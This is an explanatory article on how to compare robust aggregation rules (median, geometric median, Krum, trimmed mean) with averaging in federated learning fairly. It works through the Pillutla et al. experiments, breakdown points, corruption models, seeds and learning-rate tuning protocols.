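# Comparing robust and standard aggregation rules fairly: seeds, tuning, corruption rates and small numbers of runs

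## What is a robust aggregation rule, and what does a comparison with averaging claim?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones or different hospitals' computers. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into one model. The aggregation rule is the function the server uses to combine them. Most systems use an average, but a single wrong result from faulty hardware, mislabelled data or sabotage can shift an average by any amount. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a function whose output a minority of wrong results cannot change much.

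### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, set out the round in a general form:

1. The server picks a random set of m devices and sends them the current model parameters w.
2. Each chosen device k starts from w and takes some steps of stochastic gradient descent, that is, small corrections computed on random batches of its own data. It ends with its own parameters wₖ.
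3. The device sends wₖ, its update, to the server.
4. The server applies the aggregation rule to the m updates. The output is the model that opens the next round.

In some systems the devices send a gradient (the direction of the next correction) instead of new parameters, and the server takes the step itself. The same rules apply to either kind of vector. The standard rule, known from federated averaging (FedAvg), is the weighted mean

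w_new = (α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₘwₘ) / (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ),

where the weight αₖ is usually the number of training examples on device k. Equal weights give the ordinary mean.

Some devices may send corrupted updates. The literature calls these devices Byzantine if they may send anything, including updates coordinated with one another. Pillutla and colleagues define the corruption rate ρ as the corrupted devices' share of the total weight. Other authors use the share of devices, which can give a very different figure. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) reports that one of the six medical centres in Fed-ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion images, holds 53.4% of the training images. If only that centre sends corrupted updates, the corruption rate is 17% by device count and 53% by weight.

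### Five updates, one of them wrong

Suppose the model has a single parameter and five devices of equal weight send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100. The first four updates are honest, and their mean is 1.0. The mean of all five is 104/5 = 20.8. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0, and it stays at 1.0 whatever number the fifth device sends.

A corrupted device can also set the mean to a value it chooses. To make the mean equal 7, the fifth device sends 5 × 7 − 4.0 = 31. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove more generally that under any linear combination with non-zero weights, one device that knows the other updates can make the output any vector it chooses. Changing the weights therefore does not help unless the server already knows which device to give a weight of zero.

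### Four robust rules

The coordinate-wise median takes, for each model parameter, the median of the m values that the devices sent. The trimmed mean, also computed separately for each parameter, drops the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, give both definitions and analyse training with each.

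The geometric median treats an update as one point in space. It is the point z that minimises

α₁‖z − w₁‖ + α₂‖z − w₂‖ + … + αₘ‖z − wₘ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. Squaring the distances would give the mean back. Without the square, a far-off point pulls no harder than a near one of the same weight. No closed formula exists for z, so the server approaches it by repeated weighted averaging. With a single parameter the geometric median is the ordinary median.

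Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one of the n updates. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest other updates, where f is the number of corrupted devices the server expects, and outputs the update with the lowest score. If the five updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and f = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The updates at 1.0 score 0.01, those at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the one at 100 scores about 19,600, so Krum outputs one of the updates at 1.0. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so a federation of four hospitals is too small for it even with one faulty member. Many practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

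| Rule | Output for the five updates | What it must know about corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | nothing |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | the share β to cut at each end (here one fifth) |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | nothing |
| Krum | 1.0 | the number f of corrupted devices (here 1) |

The last column matters for a comparison because an experimenter always knows f, but a real server rarely does. In its experiments, *FUSE* (2026), a method that screens updates before aggregation, is set to reject four updates, and the attacked rounds contain four attackers. This is a legitimate test of a well-informed server, but a less well-informed one may do worse.

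### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines it as the smallest share of a sample's values whose replacement can move the output arbitrarily far. For a sample of n values, it is 1/n for the mean and, when n is large, 1/2 for the median. In a small odd sample of five updates, the median withstands two wrong values but not three, so this definition gives 3/5. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) instead uses the largest share that the rule withstands, which gives 2/5.

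Each rule above has the property that adding a constant c to every update adds c to the output, and no rule with this property can have a breakdown point above one half. Suppose there are six honest updates. In case A, an attacker adds c to the first three, and in case B, the attacker subtracts c from the last three. The updates in case A equal those in case B with c added to all six, so the two outputs differ by c. As c grows, at least one of them must move arbitrarily far from the output on the honest updates, although only half the updates were changed. The limit does not apply to a rule with a constant output, which has a breakdown point of one but learns nothing from the updates. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* gives both the argument and this exception.

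When the server weights the devices, "half" means half of the total weight. In Fed-ISIC2019, the weighted median reproduces the update from the centre that holds 53.4% of the images, even when every centre is honest. Malkani found that when that centre attacked, accuracy was close to random guessing under all but one type of attack.

When corruption stays below the breakdown point, the error is finite but can still be large. Pillutla and colleagues cite a classical bound for the geometric median. If a fraction ρ of the weight in a round is corrupted, the geometric median's distance from any chosen point is at most 2(1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) times the distance from that point to the farthest honest update. The factor is 2.25 at ρ = 10%, 3 at 25% and 11 at 45%. This is a worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

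Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* that the limit falls to 1/(2 + B²) when devices hold different kinds of data. B describes how fast the honest devices' gradients spread apart as their average gradient grows. B = 0 gives a limit of one half, and B = 1 gives one third. Their proof constructs a set of devices in which two small groups disagree with each other. The updates are the same whichever group is corrupted, and no single model suits both cases.

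### Why robustness can cost accuracy when nothing is wrong

An unusual update may be corrupted, or it may come from an honest device with unusual data. A robust rule treats the two alike, so on clean data it discards or gives less weight to real information. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a minimal example in which an odd number of honest devices hold alternating values of +1 and −1. The mean is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all output +1 or −1, which describes only about half the devices.

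They then trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 devices, none of them corrupted, with some digits much rarer than others. When all devices drew from the same mix of digits, averaging reached 98.79% accuracy and the robust rules between 97.72% and 98.62%. When the devices held different digits, averaging stayed at 98.75%, while Krum fell to 89.90%, the geometric median to 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.36%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) found a larger gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With uneven data, no attackers and one gradient per device in each round, Krum and both medians ended near 10% accuracy, which is the level of random guessing, while averaging and the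 trimmed mean stayed at around 80%.

However, the accuracy lost by using a robust rule depends on the dataset and on which average it is compared with. Malkani ran each rule with 20 seeds on real hospital data. On Fed-ISIC2019, the unweighted median reached 44.3% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies per class) and the unweighted mean reached 49.6%. On heart-disease records from four hospitals, the unweighted median reached 72.8% accuracy, 1.9 points above the unweighted mean (70.9%) but 1.5 points below the weighted mean (74.3%). A comparison that weights one rule but not the other therefore measures the effect of the weights as well as that of the rule.

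Some designs reduce this disadvantage. Centered clipping keeps every update but shortens those that lie farther than a set radius from a reference point, and it reached 98.78% in the digit experiment with uneven data. Bucketing averages the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule, which makes the rule's inputs more alike. But this averaging also spreads the corruption, so with groups of two the breakdown point can fall from 0.5 to 0.25, as *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out.

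### Three claims in one comparison

"The robust rule is better than averaging" can mean that it is more accurate under corruption, is no less accurate on clean data, or reaches its accuracy as quickly, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A claim about corruption holds for a stated attack at a stated corruption rate. It should also compare the accuracy reached under attack, because the fall from the clean result can mislead. Malkani used breast-cancer survival data from six regions and let the largest region attack. The score, which measures how well the model ranks patients by survival, fell by 22.6 points under the unweighted mean and by 5.3 under Krum. But Krum started 13 points lower (69.0 against 82.0), so the difference between the falls greatly overstates its advantage. Part of each fall (3.8 points for the mean, 4.5 for Krum) came from losing the region's honest data,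 which no aggregation rule can restore.

Testing the claim about clean data requires runs at ρ = 0 with the protection switched on. In Malkani's clean runs, for instance, Krum and the trimmed mean are still set to guard against one assumed attacker. Showing that a rule is "no worse" also requires a margin, say half a percentage point, and enough runs to rule out a larger loss. Finding no difference in a handful of runs does not establish that none exists.

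Which rule is faster depends on what one measures, because two rules may need the same number of rounds while one requires far more computation or communication per round. Krum, for example, compares every pair of updates, and Pillutla and colleagues report that their geometric median requires three times as much communication as averaging.

### Runs, seeds and false differences

A run is one complete training with one setting and one seed. The seed is a number that fixes the run's pseudorandom choices: the initial parameters, which devices take part in each round, the order of the training batches, and any random noise in the attack. A different seed gives a different result, even when the rule, data and attack are the same. Two rules can therefore differ in reported accuracy for reasons unrelated to aggregation, and there are four main ones.

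Tuning is one of them. A learning rate (the size of each correction step) that suits one rule may make the other fail. On the breast-cancer data, the published benchmark's learning rate caused 10 of 20 clean runs with averaging to collapse. A robust rule that didn't collapse at that rate would have looked better even with no corruption. Malkani lowered the rate from 0.1 to 0.003 before making any comparisons.

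Chance can produce a difference that large. With the benchmark's original settings, five runs of averaging on those data had a mean score of 0.710 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.196. At that spread, the means of two independent batches of five runs of the same rule would typically differ by about 0.1.

Which aggregation rule performs better can depend on the attack. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for such experiments, show that the trimmed mean performs well under one attack and poorly under two others. Some attacks also have no effect in particular settings. The "A Little Is Enough" attack hides the corrupted update within the natural spread of the honest ones, using a formula to set its distance from the mean. With four or six devices and one attacker, the formula gives zero, so the attacker sends the exact mean of all updates.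 Malkani excluded those runs and set the distance to one standard deviation instead. On the heart-disease data, that attack lowered the score of the worst-served honest hospital by only 0.3 points under the unweighted mean, but by 9.5 points under the median.

The number of training rounds affects the comparison because models improve at different speeds under different rules. The benchmark's default for the heart-disease data is 15 rounds, and averaging was still improving at that point. Malkani trained for 106 rounds. Even with equal training, the result depends on which rounds the experimenter reports. *FUSE* averages the last ten rounds, whereas ByzFL records the highest test accuracy at any point in the run, so a model that peaks early and then collapses under attack is still scored at its peak.

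## How did one early study set up the comparison, and what did it show?

Pillutla and colleagues first presented their experiments at a workshop in June 2019 and published a later version in a journal in 2022. They compared averaging with the geometric median on three models, at corruption rates from zero to one quarter. In the 2019 manuscript, they claim that the geometric median outperforms averaging when corruption is high, matches it when corruption is low but with three times as much communication, and can be used without knowing the corruption level. Some of the evidence that qualifies these claims appears only in the supplement.

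### Tasks, devices and models

The first task uses EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes (ten digits plus upper- and lower-case letters). Each device holds the characters of one writer. Pillutla and colleagues discarded writers with fewer than 100 images, drew 1,000 of the remaining 3,461 at random and kept the same 1,000 throughout. The devices held fairly similar amounts of data, between 92 and 418 training images each, with a median of 160. The researchers trained two models on this task. The linear model scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels. The convolutional network (ConvNet) is a neural network that detects local patterns in an image and combines them.

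The other task is to predict the next character of text in Shakespeare's plays from the previous 20. Each of the 628 devices holds the lines of one role, such as Brutus. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one character at a time and carries information forward. The median role has 1,170 training examples, and the largest has 70,600, about 3% of the total.

In each round the server picked 100 of the 1,000 writers or 31 of the 628 roles. Both rules weighted each device by its number of training examples, so this comparison avoids the confusion between weighted and unweighted rules described above.

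### Two kinds of corruption

In the experiments with data corruption, the corrupted devices followed the training procedure correctly but used altered data. Their EMNIST images had black and white swapped. Their Shakespeare text ran backwards, so the model had to predict each character from the ones that follow it. The labels stayed the same in both cases. This corruption resembles a fault, such as a wrongly configured camera, more than an attempt to do as much damage as possible.

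The other kind, which Pillutla and colleagues call omniscient corruption, is an attack on the average itself. Let H be the weighted sum of the honest devices' updates in a round, C the weighted sum of the updates that the corrupted devices would have sent if they were honest, and A the total weight of the corrupted devices. Every corrupted device sends

v = −(2H + C)/A.

The corrupted devices, with total weight A, each send an update v chosen so that A × v = −2H − C. Here H is the weighted sum of the honest devices' updates, and C is the weighted sum the corrupted devices would have contributed without corruption. The total becomes H − 2H − C = −(H + C), so the average is exactly the negative of its uncorrupted value. For example, suppose five devices of weight 1 would all send 1.0 without corruption. If one is corrupted, it sends −(2 × 4 + 1) = −9, and the mean becomes (4 − 9)/5 = −1. The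 geometric median is still 1.0.

Pillutla and colleagues added randomly chosen devices to the corrupted set until their combined weight just exceeded the intended corruption rate, ρ. This comes close to ρ on EMNIST but can overshoot it on Shakespeare, where adding the largest role last would turn an intended 1% into 3% or 4%.

### Tuning, seeds and measurement

The learning rate started at γ₀ and fell by a constant factor at regular intervals:

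γₜ = γ₀ × q^⌊t/t₀⌋,

where t is the round, t₀ the number of rounds between reductions and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Pillutla and colleagues held out 20% of the training data for validation and chose γ₀ and q by grid search, which means trying every combination from a list. They did this search with averaging only, on clean data, and kept the values with the highest validation accuracy after a fixed number of rounds. They then used those values for both rules and at every corruption rate.

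This procedure prevents an experimenter from tuning the robust rule to a particular attack. It may also favour averaging, because the geometric median had no separate learning-rate search. At least as far as learning rates are concerned, a win for the geometric median is therefore more convincing than a loss. The other shared settings, such as the batch size and the number of passes over a device's data, use values that earlier work recommended for averaging.

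Each experiment consisted of five runs with different seeds. The plots show the mean of the five as a solid line and the range from minimum to maximum as a shaded band, which is not a confidence interval. Pillutla and colleagues do not state whether the two rules ran on the same five seeds. For the ConvNet and LSTM models, the seed does not fully determine a run. Pillutla and colleagues warn on their code page that these experiments used graphics processors, whose computations are non-deterministic, and that nobody can reproduce the results perfectly.

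The test data stayed clean in the experiments with data corruption, which was the right choice for this question. If the test set had also contained negatives, a model could have gained accuracy by learning to recognize them, and a rule that admitted the corrupted updates might have looked better as a result.

### Three averaging calls per round

The plots have two alternative horizontal axes because a round costs more with the geometric median. In many federated systems the server cannot see individual updates. A cryptographic protocol, secure averaging, gives it only their weighted average. Pillutla and colleagues therefore compute the geometric median as a sequence of weighted averages:

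1. The server sends its current estimate z to the chosen devices.
2. Device k computes the weight βₖ = αₖ / max(ν, ‖z − wₖ‖), so an update far from z gets a small weight. The constant ν = 10⁻⁶ prevents division by zero.
3. The protocol returns the average of the updates under these new weights, and this becomes the next z.

Each pass requires one call to the secure-averaging protocol. With the five updates from the earlier example (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100) and a starting estimate of zero, the first three calls give 1.24, 1.08 and 1.06, which approach the exact value of 1.0.

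Pillutla and colleagues allowed the geometric median three calls per round and averaging one. After 300 calls, averaging has therefore completed 300 rounds and the geometric median 100. They plotted accuracy against both rounds and calls, so a reader can see whether a slower curve reflects slower learning or only more calls per round.

The method also narrows what "robust" means here. A corrupted device can send any update, but because devices compute their own weights, the study has to assume that it keeps that update fixed over the three calls and reports its weight honestly. Neither the experiments nor the theory covers a device that cheats during aggregation. Pillutla and colleagues accept this limit because, they note, no rule built only from secure averages can withstand such a device.

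### Data corruption: one win in three models

Pillutla and colleagues compared the rules across corruption rates by averaging the highest test accuracy from each of the five runs. Each run continued until it converged or used up a communication budget. Using the highest accuracy can overstate the performance of a rule whose accuracy fluctuates.

| | EMNIST, linear model | EMNIST, ConvNet | Shakespeare, LSTM |
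|---|---|---|---|
| Devices per round | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 31 of 628 |
| Rounds in the tuning runs | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Highest accuracy under data corruption | geometric median more robust | averaging better; geometric median had not converged | identical curves |
| Averaging under omniscient corruption | diverged | diverged | diverged, except at ρ = 1% |

On the linear model, the geometric median was more robust, and its accuracy was steadier from round to round when a quarter of the weight was corrupted. The form of the corruption may explain why this model needed protection. If the model gives an image the score s for a class, and S is the sum of that class's pixel weights, it gives the image's negative the score S − s. Apart from the constant S, a high score for an image therefore means a low score for its negative. Honest and corrupted devices thus push the model's weights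 in opposite directions, and the model cannot easily fit both.

A ConvNet is flexible enough to learn both ordinary images and negatives, so the same corruption may harm it less. Pillutla and colleagues do not offer this explanation; they say only that the behaviour of neural networks trained on corrupted data is poorly understood in general.

Pillutla and colleagues give two different accounts of the ConvNet result. The main text says that both rules perform similarly on the ConvNet and the LSTM. The supplement says that plain averaging is better on the ConvNet, and that the geometric median on this model was the only combination that failed to converge within the communication budget. The supplement's account is more informative, but it doesn't establish why the geometric median did worse. If both rules had the same budget of calls, the geometric median had only a third as many rounds.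 With more training it might have caught up, or it might have settled at a lower accuracy. The learning rate is another possible cause, since it was chosen in a search that used averaging over 1,000 rounds. Averaging had converged by round 2,000, and Pillutla and colleagues extended its curve from there to the end of the plot, so the missing evidence is a set of longer runs with the geometric median.

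The two rules gave identical curves on the LSTM. This could be because both resisted the corruption or because it degraded both equally, so the result does not establish that the geometric median protected the model.

For corrupted data, the claim that the geometric median outperforms averaging at high corruption therefore holds on one of the three models, the simplest. The robust rule showed no advantage in these experiments for training a neural network on data with this sort of fault.

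### Omniscient corruption: a clear win against an attack on the mean

Under omniscient corruption the difference was much larger. Averaging diverged, meaning its parameters moved away from any useful model instead of settling. Distributed stochastic gradient descent, a third method in which each device takes one step per round and the server averages the results, also diverged. The geometric median converged even at a corruption rate of one quarter. When only one rule produces a working model, five runs are enough to see the difference, and a slightly better learning rate is unlikely to reverse it.

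The exception was averaging with the LSTM at a corruption rate of 1%, which did not diverge. Pillutla and colleagues put the chance that a round included any corrupted device at about 5%. The server picks 31 of 628 roles each round, so any one role also has about a 5% chance of being picked, which suggests that a single large role probably accounted for the whole 1%. The attack would then have struck in about 10 of every 200 rounds, leaving the model time to recover in between. On EMNIST, 1% of the weight amounts to about ten writers, and a random sample of 100 writers includes at least one of those ten in roughly 65% of rounds. The same nominal corruption rate therefore led to much more frequent attacks on EMNIST.

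This evidence strongly supports the first claim, but for a particular kind of attack. The formula for v gives the value that reverses the mean, so the attack exploits the main weakness of averaging. The experiments show that averaging can fail completely where the geometric median does not. Pillutla and colleagues tested no attack designed against the geometric median, so their results don't show how well it would do against an attacker who knew the server was using it.

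The researchers examined whether the geometric median worked for the intended reason. They stopped runs that used averaging at a fixed round, computed the geometric median of the updates from that round, and compared each update's weight in it with its weight in the mean. The corrupted updates received lower weights in the geometric median, as the theory predicts. For omniscient corruption, they had to apply the attack by hand to updates from a clean run, because averaging under that attack did not produce a usable model.

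### Low corruption: equal rounds, but a small loss in accuracy

With clean data or 1% data corruption, the two rules performed the same when plotted against rounds, but averaging was faster when plotted against calls. This fits the claim that the other rule performs as well as averaging but needs three times as much communication. The ConvNet runs that never converged are a reason not to extend that claim to every model.

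Later results weaken the claim of equality. In slides on the journal version, Pillutla and colleagues report that the geometric median was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than averaging on EMNIST at zero corruption. In the article, they write that it can be marginally worse on clean data, which they link to differences between the devices' data. This is consistent with the clean-data losses described earlier.

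Whether 1.4 points is a small loss depends on the use. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's announcement of a talk on the published work calls the method "competitive" with averaging at low corruption, and the 2019 abstract uses the same word. That description can't be tested without a stated margin. A user who had set a margin of half a point in advance would find the observed loss too large. Someone worried about an attack like the omniscient one would probably accept losing 1.4 points to have a model that still trains.

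The loss may also be avoidable. In one extension, each device keeps part of the model to itself and the server aggregates only the shared part. On the poster for the journal version, Pillutla and colleagues report that this reduces the gap at zero corruption to 0.3 points for the linear model. Averaging has the same personal component in this comparison, so the smaller gap does not come from giving only the robust rule a better model.

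### The number of calls and the number of devices

The geometric median's formula needs no information about corruption, as claimed, but the method also has settings. In two experiments in the supplement on the linear EMNIST model, the best values of these settings depended on the corruption rate.

In one experiment, Pillutla and colleagues varied the limit on calls per round. A low limit gave faster progress at low corruption, but more calls worked better at high corruption. They chose three as a compromise and describe the choice as "justified in hindsight" by this experiment. The learning rate, by contrast, had been fixed from clean runs alone. A fully blind test would have set the call limit before any corrupted run. The hindsight matters for a strict reading of the claim, although its practical effect may be modest, since their later poster includes a version with a single call per round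 that is also more robust than averaging. Someone who deploys the rule would not have such an experiment at the true corruption rate to guide the choice of limit.

The other experiment varied the number of devices per round. At low corruption, 50 devices were enough for good performance and 10 were too few. With omniscient corruption at one quarter, a few runs with 10 or 50 devices diverged even with the geometric median. A small random sample can contain a much higher rate of corruption than the population it comes from. The main EMNIST experiments used 100 devices per round, so the convergence they reported may not carry over to a project with a dozen hospitals.

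### What later studies kept

The limit of three calls became a convention. *FedSECA* (2024), which proposes a rule based on a vote over the sign of each gradient coordinate, uses the geometric median as a baseline and computes it with three iterations. However, it weights all devices equally, whereas Pillutla and colleagues weighted them by their data. The two versions can give different results on uneven data, so using the same name and limit does not make the two studies' accuracies comparable.

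Later comparisons have used more attacks. The workshop version, *FedSECA* (2025), tests ten robust rules under seven attacks on three datasets, and reports that every existing rule fails against at least some of the attacks. The wider range of attacks addresses the main gap in the 2019 design, whose only deliberate attack targeted the mean.

Reporting results by corruption rate also remained good practice. Karimireddy and colleagues, who cite the geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues, recommend that anyone claiming robustness disclose the corrupted share their method assumes. Malkani later used 20 seeds instead of five.

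## How should each rule be tuned?

Tuning means training a model with different settings, such as learning rates, and keeping those that give the best validation accuracy. Pillutla and colleagues tuned averaging on clean data and gave the geometric median the same learning rate. Tuning the geometric median separately, or tuning both rules under attack, could have changed the accuracies even with the same rules. The right protocol depends on what the server would know in the situation the experiment represents.

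### Four protocols

| Protocol | Settings | Question | Rule it tends to favour | Possible without knowing the corruption rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared clean tuning | the best ones for the mean at ρ = 0, for both rules | What happens if a team replaces the mean and changes nothing else? | the mean on clean data; either rule under attack | yes |
| Separate clean tuning | the best ones for each rule at ρ = 0 | How do the rules compare when a team sets up each one carefully before any attack? | the rule that gets the more thorough search | yes |
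| Tuning at each corruption rate | the best ones for each rule in each cell | How well could each rule do if the server knew what it faced? | the rule whose best settings change more | no |
| Worst-case tuning | for each rule, the ones with the highest minimum accuracy over a list of attacks | What accuracy can one fixed choice secure against everything on the list? | usually the robust rule | yes, with an assumed upper limit and simulated attacks |

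Shared clean tuning suits a team that already trains with averaging and is considering a drop-in replacement. On clean data the test is conservative, because only the mean was tuned, as in the study by Pillutla and colleagues. If the robust rule does poorly, it may just need a different learning rate.

Under attack, the test is no longer conservative in this sense, because the mean also runs with settings chosen for other conditions. For example, in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), four airlines train a model that predicts how long an engine will last, and one of them multiplies its update by −2 before sending it. Suppose that all four have equal weight and would honestly send the same update u. The median is then u, while the mean is (3u − 2u)/4 = u/4, which has the right direction but a quarter of the right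 length. The median may be well ahead after a fixed number of rounds, but multiplying the mean by four would close the gap completely.

Mitra and colleagues also tested a multiplier of −10. This gives a mean of (3u − 10u)/4 = −1.75u, which points the wrong way, so no positive learning rate can correct it. Tuning the mean's learning rate under attack can therefore help a lot against one attack and not at all against another. The fourfold correction also requires knowing the attack. On clean data it would make every step four times too long, and training might diverge.

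Tuning each rule separately on clean data removes the objection that the robust rule had to use the standard rule's learning rate. A team can do this before deployment if it has trustworthy data to tune on. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much effort goes into each search.

Tuning at each corruption rate gives an upper limit on performance. The operator of a real server can't count on reaching it, because they would need to know the attack and the corruption rate in advance. This tuning is mainly useful for diagnosis. If averaging still fails after a thorough search in the same cell, a badly chosen learning rate is not the reason.

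Worst-case tuning asks the server to commit to one choice. Suppose a rule has two possible learning rates and faces two attacks, with these invented accuracies:

| Learning rate | Attack A | Attack B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 70% | 55% |

Worst-case tuning selects a learning rate of 0.01, which gives a worst-case accuracy of 55%. An experimenter who tunes separately for each attack would report 80% and 70%, and then give 70% as the worst case, which no single learning rate achieves. The worst case after separate tuning is never lower than with one fixed choice, and it is often higher. The list of attacks should also include the clean case, because otherwise tuning may give up a lot of accuracy on clean data to gain a little under attack.

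### Why the best learning rate changes under corruption

There is a theoretical reason to expect that settings chosen on clean data will be wrong under corruption. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, analyse training in which n devices draw their data from the same source and a fixed share δ of the devices is corrupted. Their δ is thus the corruption rate by device count. Each honest device sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients:

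m_new = (1 − β) × g + β × m_old,

where g is the latest gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, so β = 0.9 corresponds to about ten. The server applies a robust rule to these vectors and takes a step.

After T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient, which is zero when the model has nothing left to correct, is at most of the order

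√( (σ²/T) × (1/n + δ) ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in one device's gradient. The term 1/n is familiar from ordinary averaging, in which the noise of many devices partly cancels out. The term δ appears because corrupted devices can hide a small, consistent error within the honest noise. Adding more devices does not reduce this term if the corrupted share stays the same.

On clean data, practitioners often raise the learning rate as n grows, because a less noisy direction permits a longer step. Under linear scaling the learning rate grows in proportion to n, and under square-root scaling in proportion to √n. Karimireddy and colleagues advise replacing 1/n with 1/n + δ in either calculation. This amounts to pretending that the number of devices is

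1/(1/n + δ) = n/(1 + δn).

If five of 25 devices are corrupted, δ = 0.2 and 1/n + δ = 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24. This is six times the clean value of 0.04, so the 25 devices are equivalent to only about 4.2 clean ones. If the best learning rate on clean data was 0.1, linear scaling reduces it to about 0.017 and square-root scaling to about 0.041. The same scaling applies to 1 − β. A clean value of β = 0.9 becomes about 0.983 with linear scaling or 0.959 with square-root scaling, and each device averages about 60 or 24 gradients instead of ten.

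One formula in the remark that gives this advice has the step size growing with δ, which contradicts both the surrounding text and the theorem behind it. In the theorem, the learning rate is the smaller of 1/(8L) and

√( (F + 5cδσ²/(16L)) / (20LTσ² × (2/n + cδ)) ).

F is how far the starting loss is above the lowest possible loss, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and c measures how inaccurate the robust rule is. The corruption rate δ appears in the denominator, so the learning rate falls as δ rises, although a smaller term in δ in the numerator can partly offset this.

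The theorem supports the direction of the change much better than its size. With c = 1 and the extra term in the numerator left out, the sum 2/n + cδ rises from 0.08 to 0.28 in the example, and the learning rate falls by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.4 under square-root scaling and 6 under linear scaling. The value of c is also very uncertain. Karimireddy and colleagues prove c = 4,000 for centered clipping, the rule they propose, but only for corruption rates up to 10%, and they say they did not try to optimise these constants. If 1/(8L) is the smaller of the two values both with and without corruption, the recommended learning rate doesn't change. When only about one device in n is corrupted, Karimireddy and colleagues consider the clean settings adequate.

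The best settings may also differ between two robust rules at the same corruption rate. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, describe each rule by a coefficient κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. The plain mean without attackers has κ = 0. In their convergence theorem for a method with two layers of momentum, the largest permitted step size shrinks as κ grows. If the devices' loss functions are equally smooth and the other settings stay the same, the limit for κ = 1 is one third of the limit for κ = 0. The proof assumes a step size within this limit, but the best step size in practice may be larger.

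An experimenter can't use these results to tune the mean under attack. Both theorems assume a rule with bounded error, but the mean's error is unbounded once a single device can send anything.

The experiments that accompany the theory do not apply the scaling. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25 devices, with five corrupted under most attacks, which is the case in the example. All the robust rules used a learning rate of 0.1 until the 75th of 100 passes over the data and 0.01 afterwards. Momentum generally improved every rule they tested. A study that used momentum only with its new rule would therefore overstate that rule's advantage, because momentum could have improved the competing rules too.

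Two studies can also report the same learning rate and β but take steps of different sizes, because they define momentum differently. Many programs use m_new = g + β × m_old, without the factor 1 − β. This is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by 1 − β, so with β = 0.9, a rate of 0.1 acts like a rate of 1.0 in the version above.

### What comparisons of optimisers found

Researchers who compare optimisers have studied unequal tuning for longer than those who compare aggregation rules. An optimiser turns gradients into model updates, so replacing one raises much the same tuning problem as replacing an aggregation rule. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) argued that a comparison should state how many trials each method received, because the ranking can depend on that number. They trained models with many randomly chosen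 settings, then repeatedly drew B of the results and recorded the best of each draw. The average of these best results estimates what a user with B trials can expect.

An invented example shows why the number of trials matters. Rule E reaches 85% accuracy in one tenth of its possible settings and 60% in the rest. Rule F reaches 80% in all of its settings. The expected best accuracy of E after B random trials is 85 − 25 × 0.9ᴮ, which is 62.5% with one trial and 79.9% with 15. E is ahead of F only from 16 trials on. If a report gave only the best accuracy found, E would appear to win by five points, and readers could not tell how many trials that took.

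Teja S and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate of Adam, a widely used optimiser, was the most reliable option on nine tasks, even with large budgets. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, extended the comparison to 15 optimisers, eight tasks and more than 50,000 runs, with budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 trials. No optimiser was clearly best across the tasks, and trying several with default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one. Schmidt and colleagues cite an earlier study by Choi and colleagues, who suspected that the search range explains rankings more than any other factor.

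Newer work suggests that the problem persists. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined methods that, according to most of their inventors, train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. A new method could therefore appear twice as fast as the untuned recipe without being any better than tuned AdamW.

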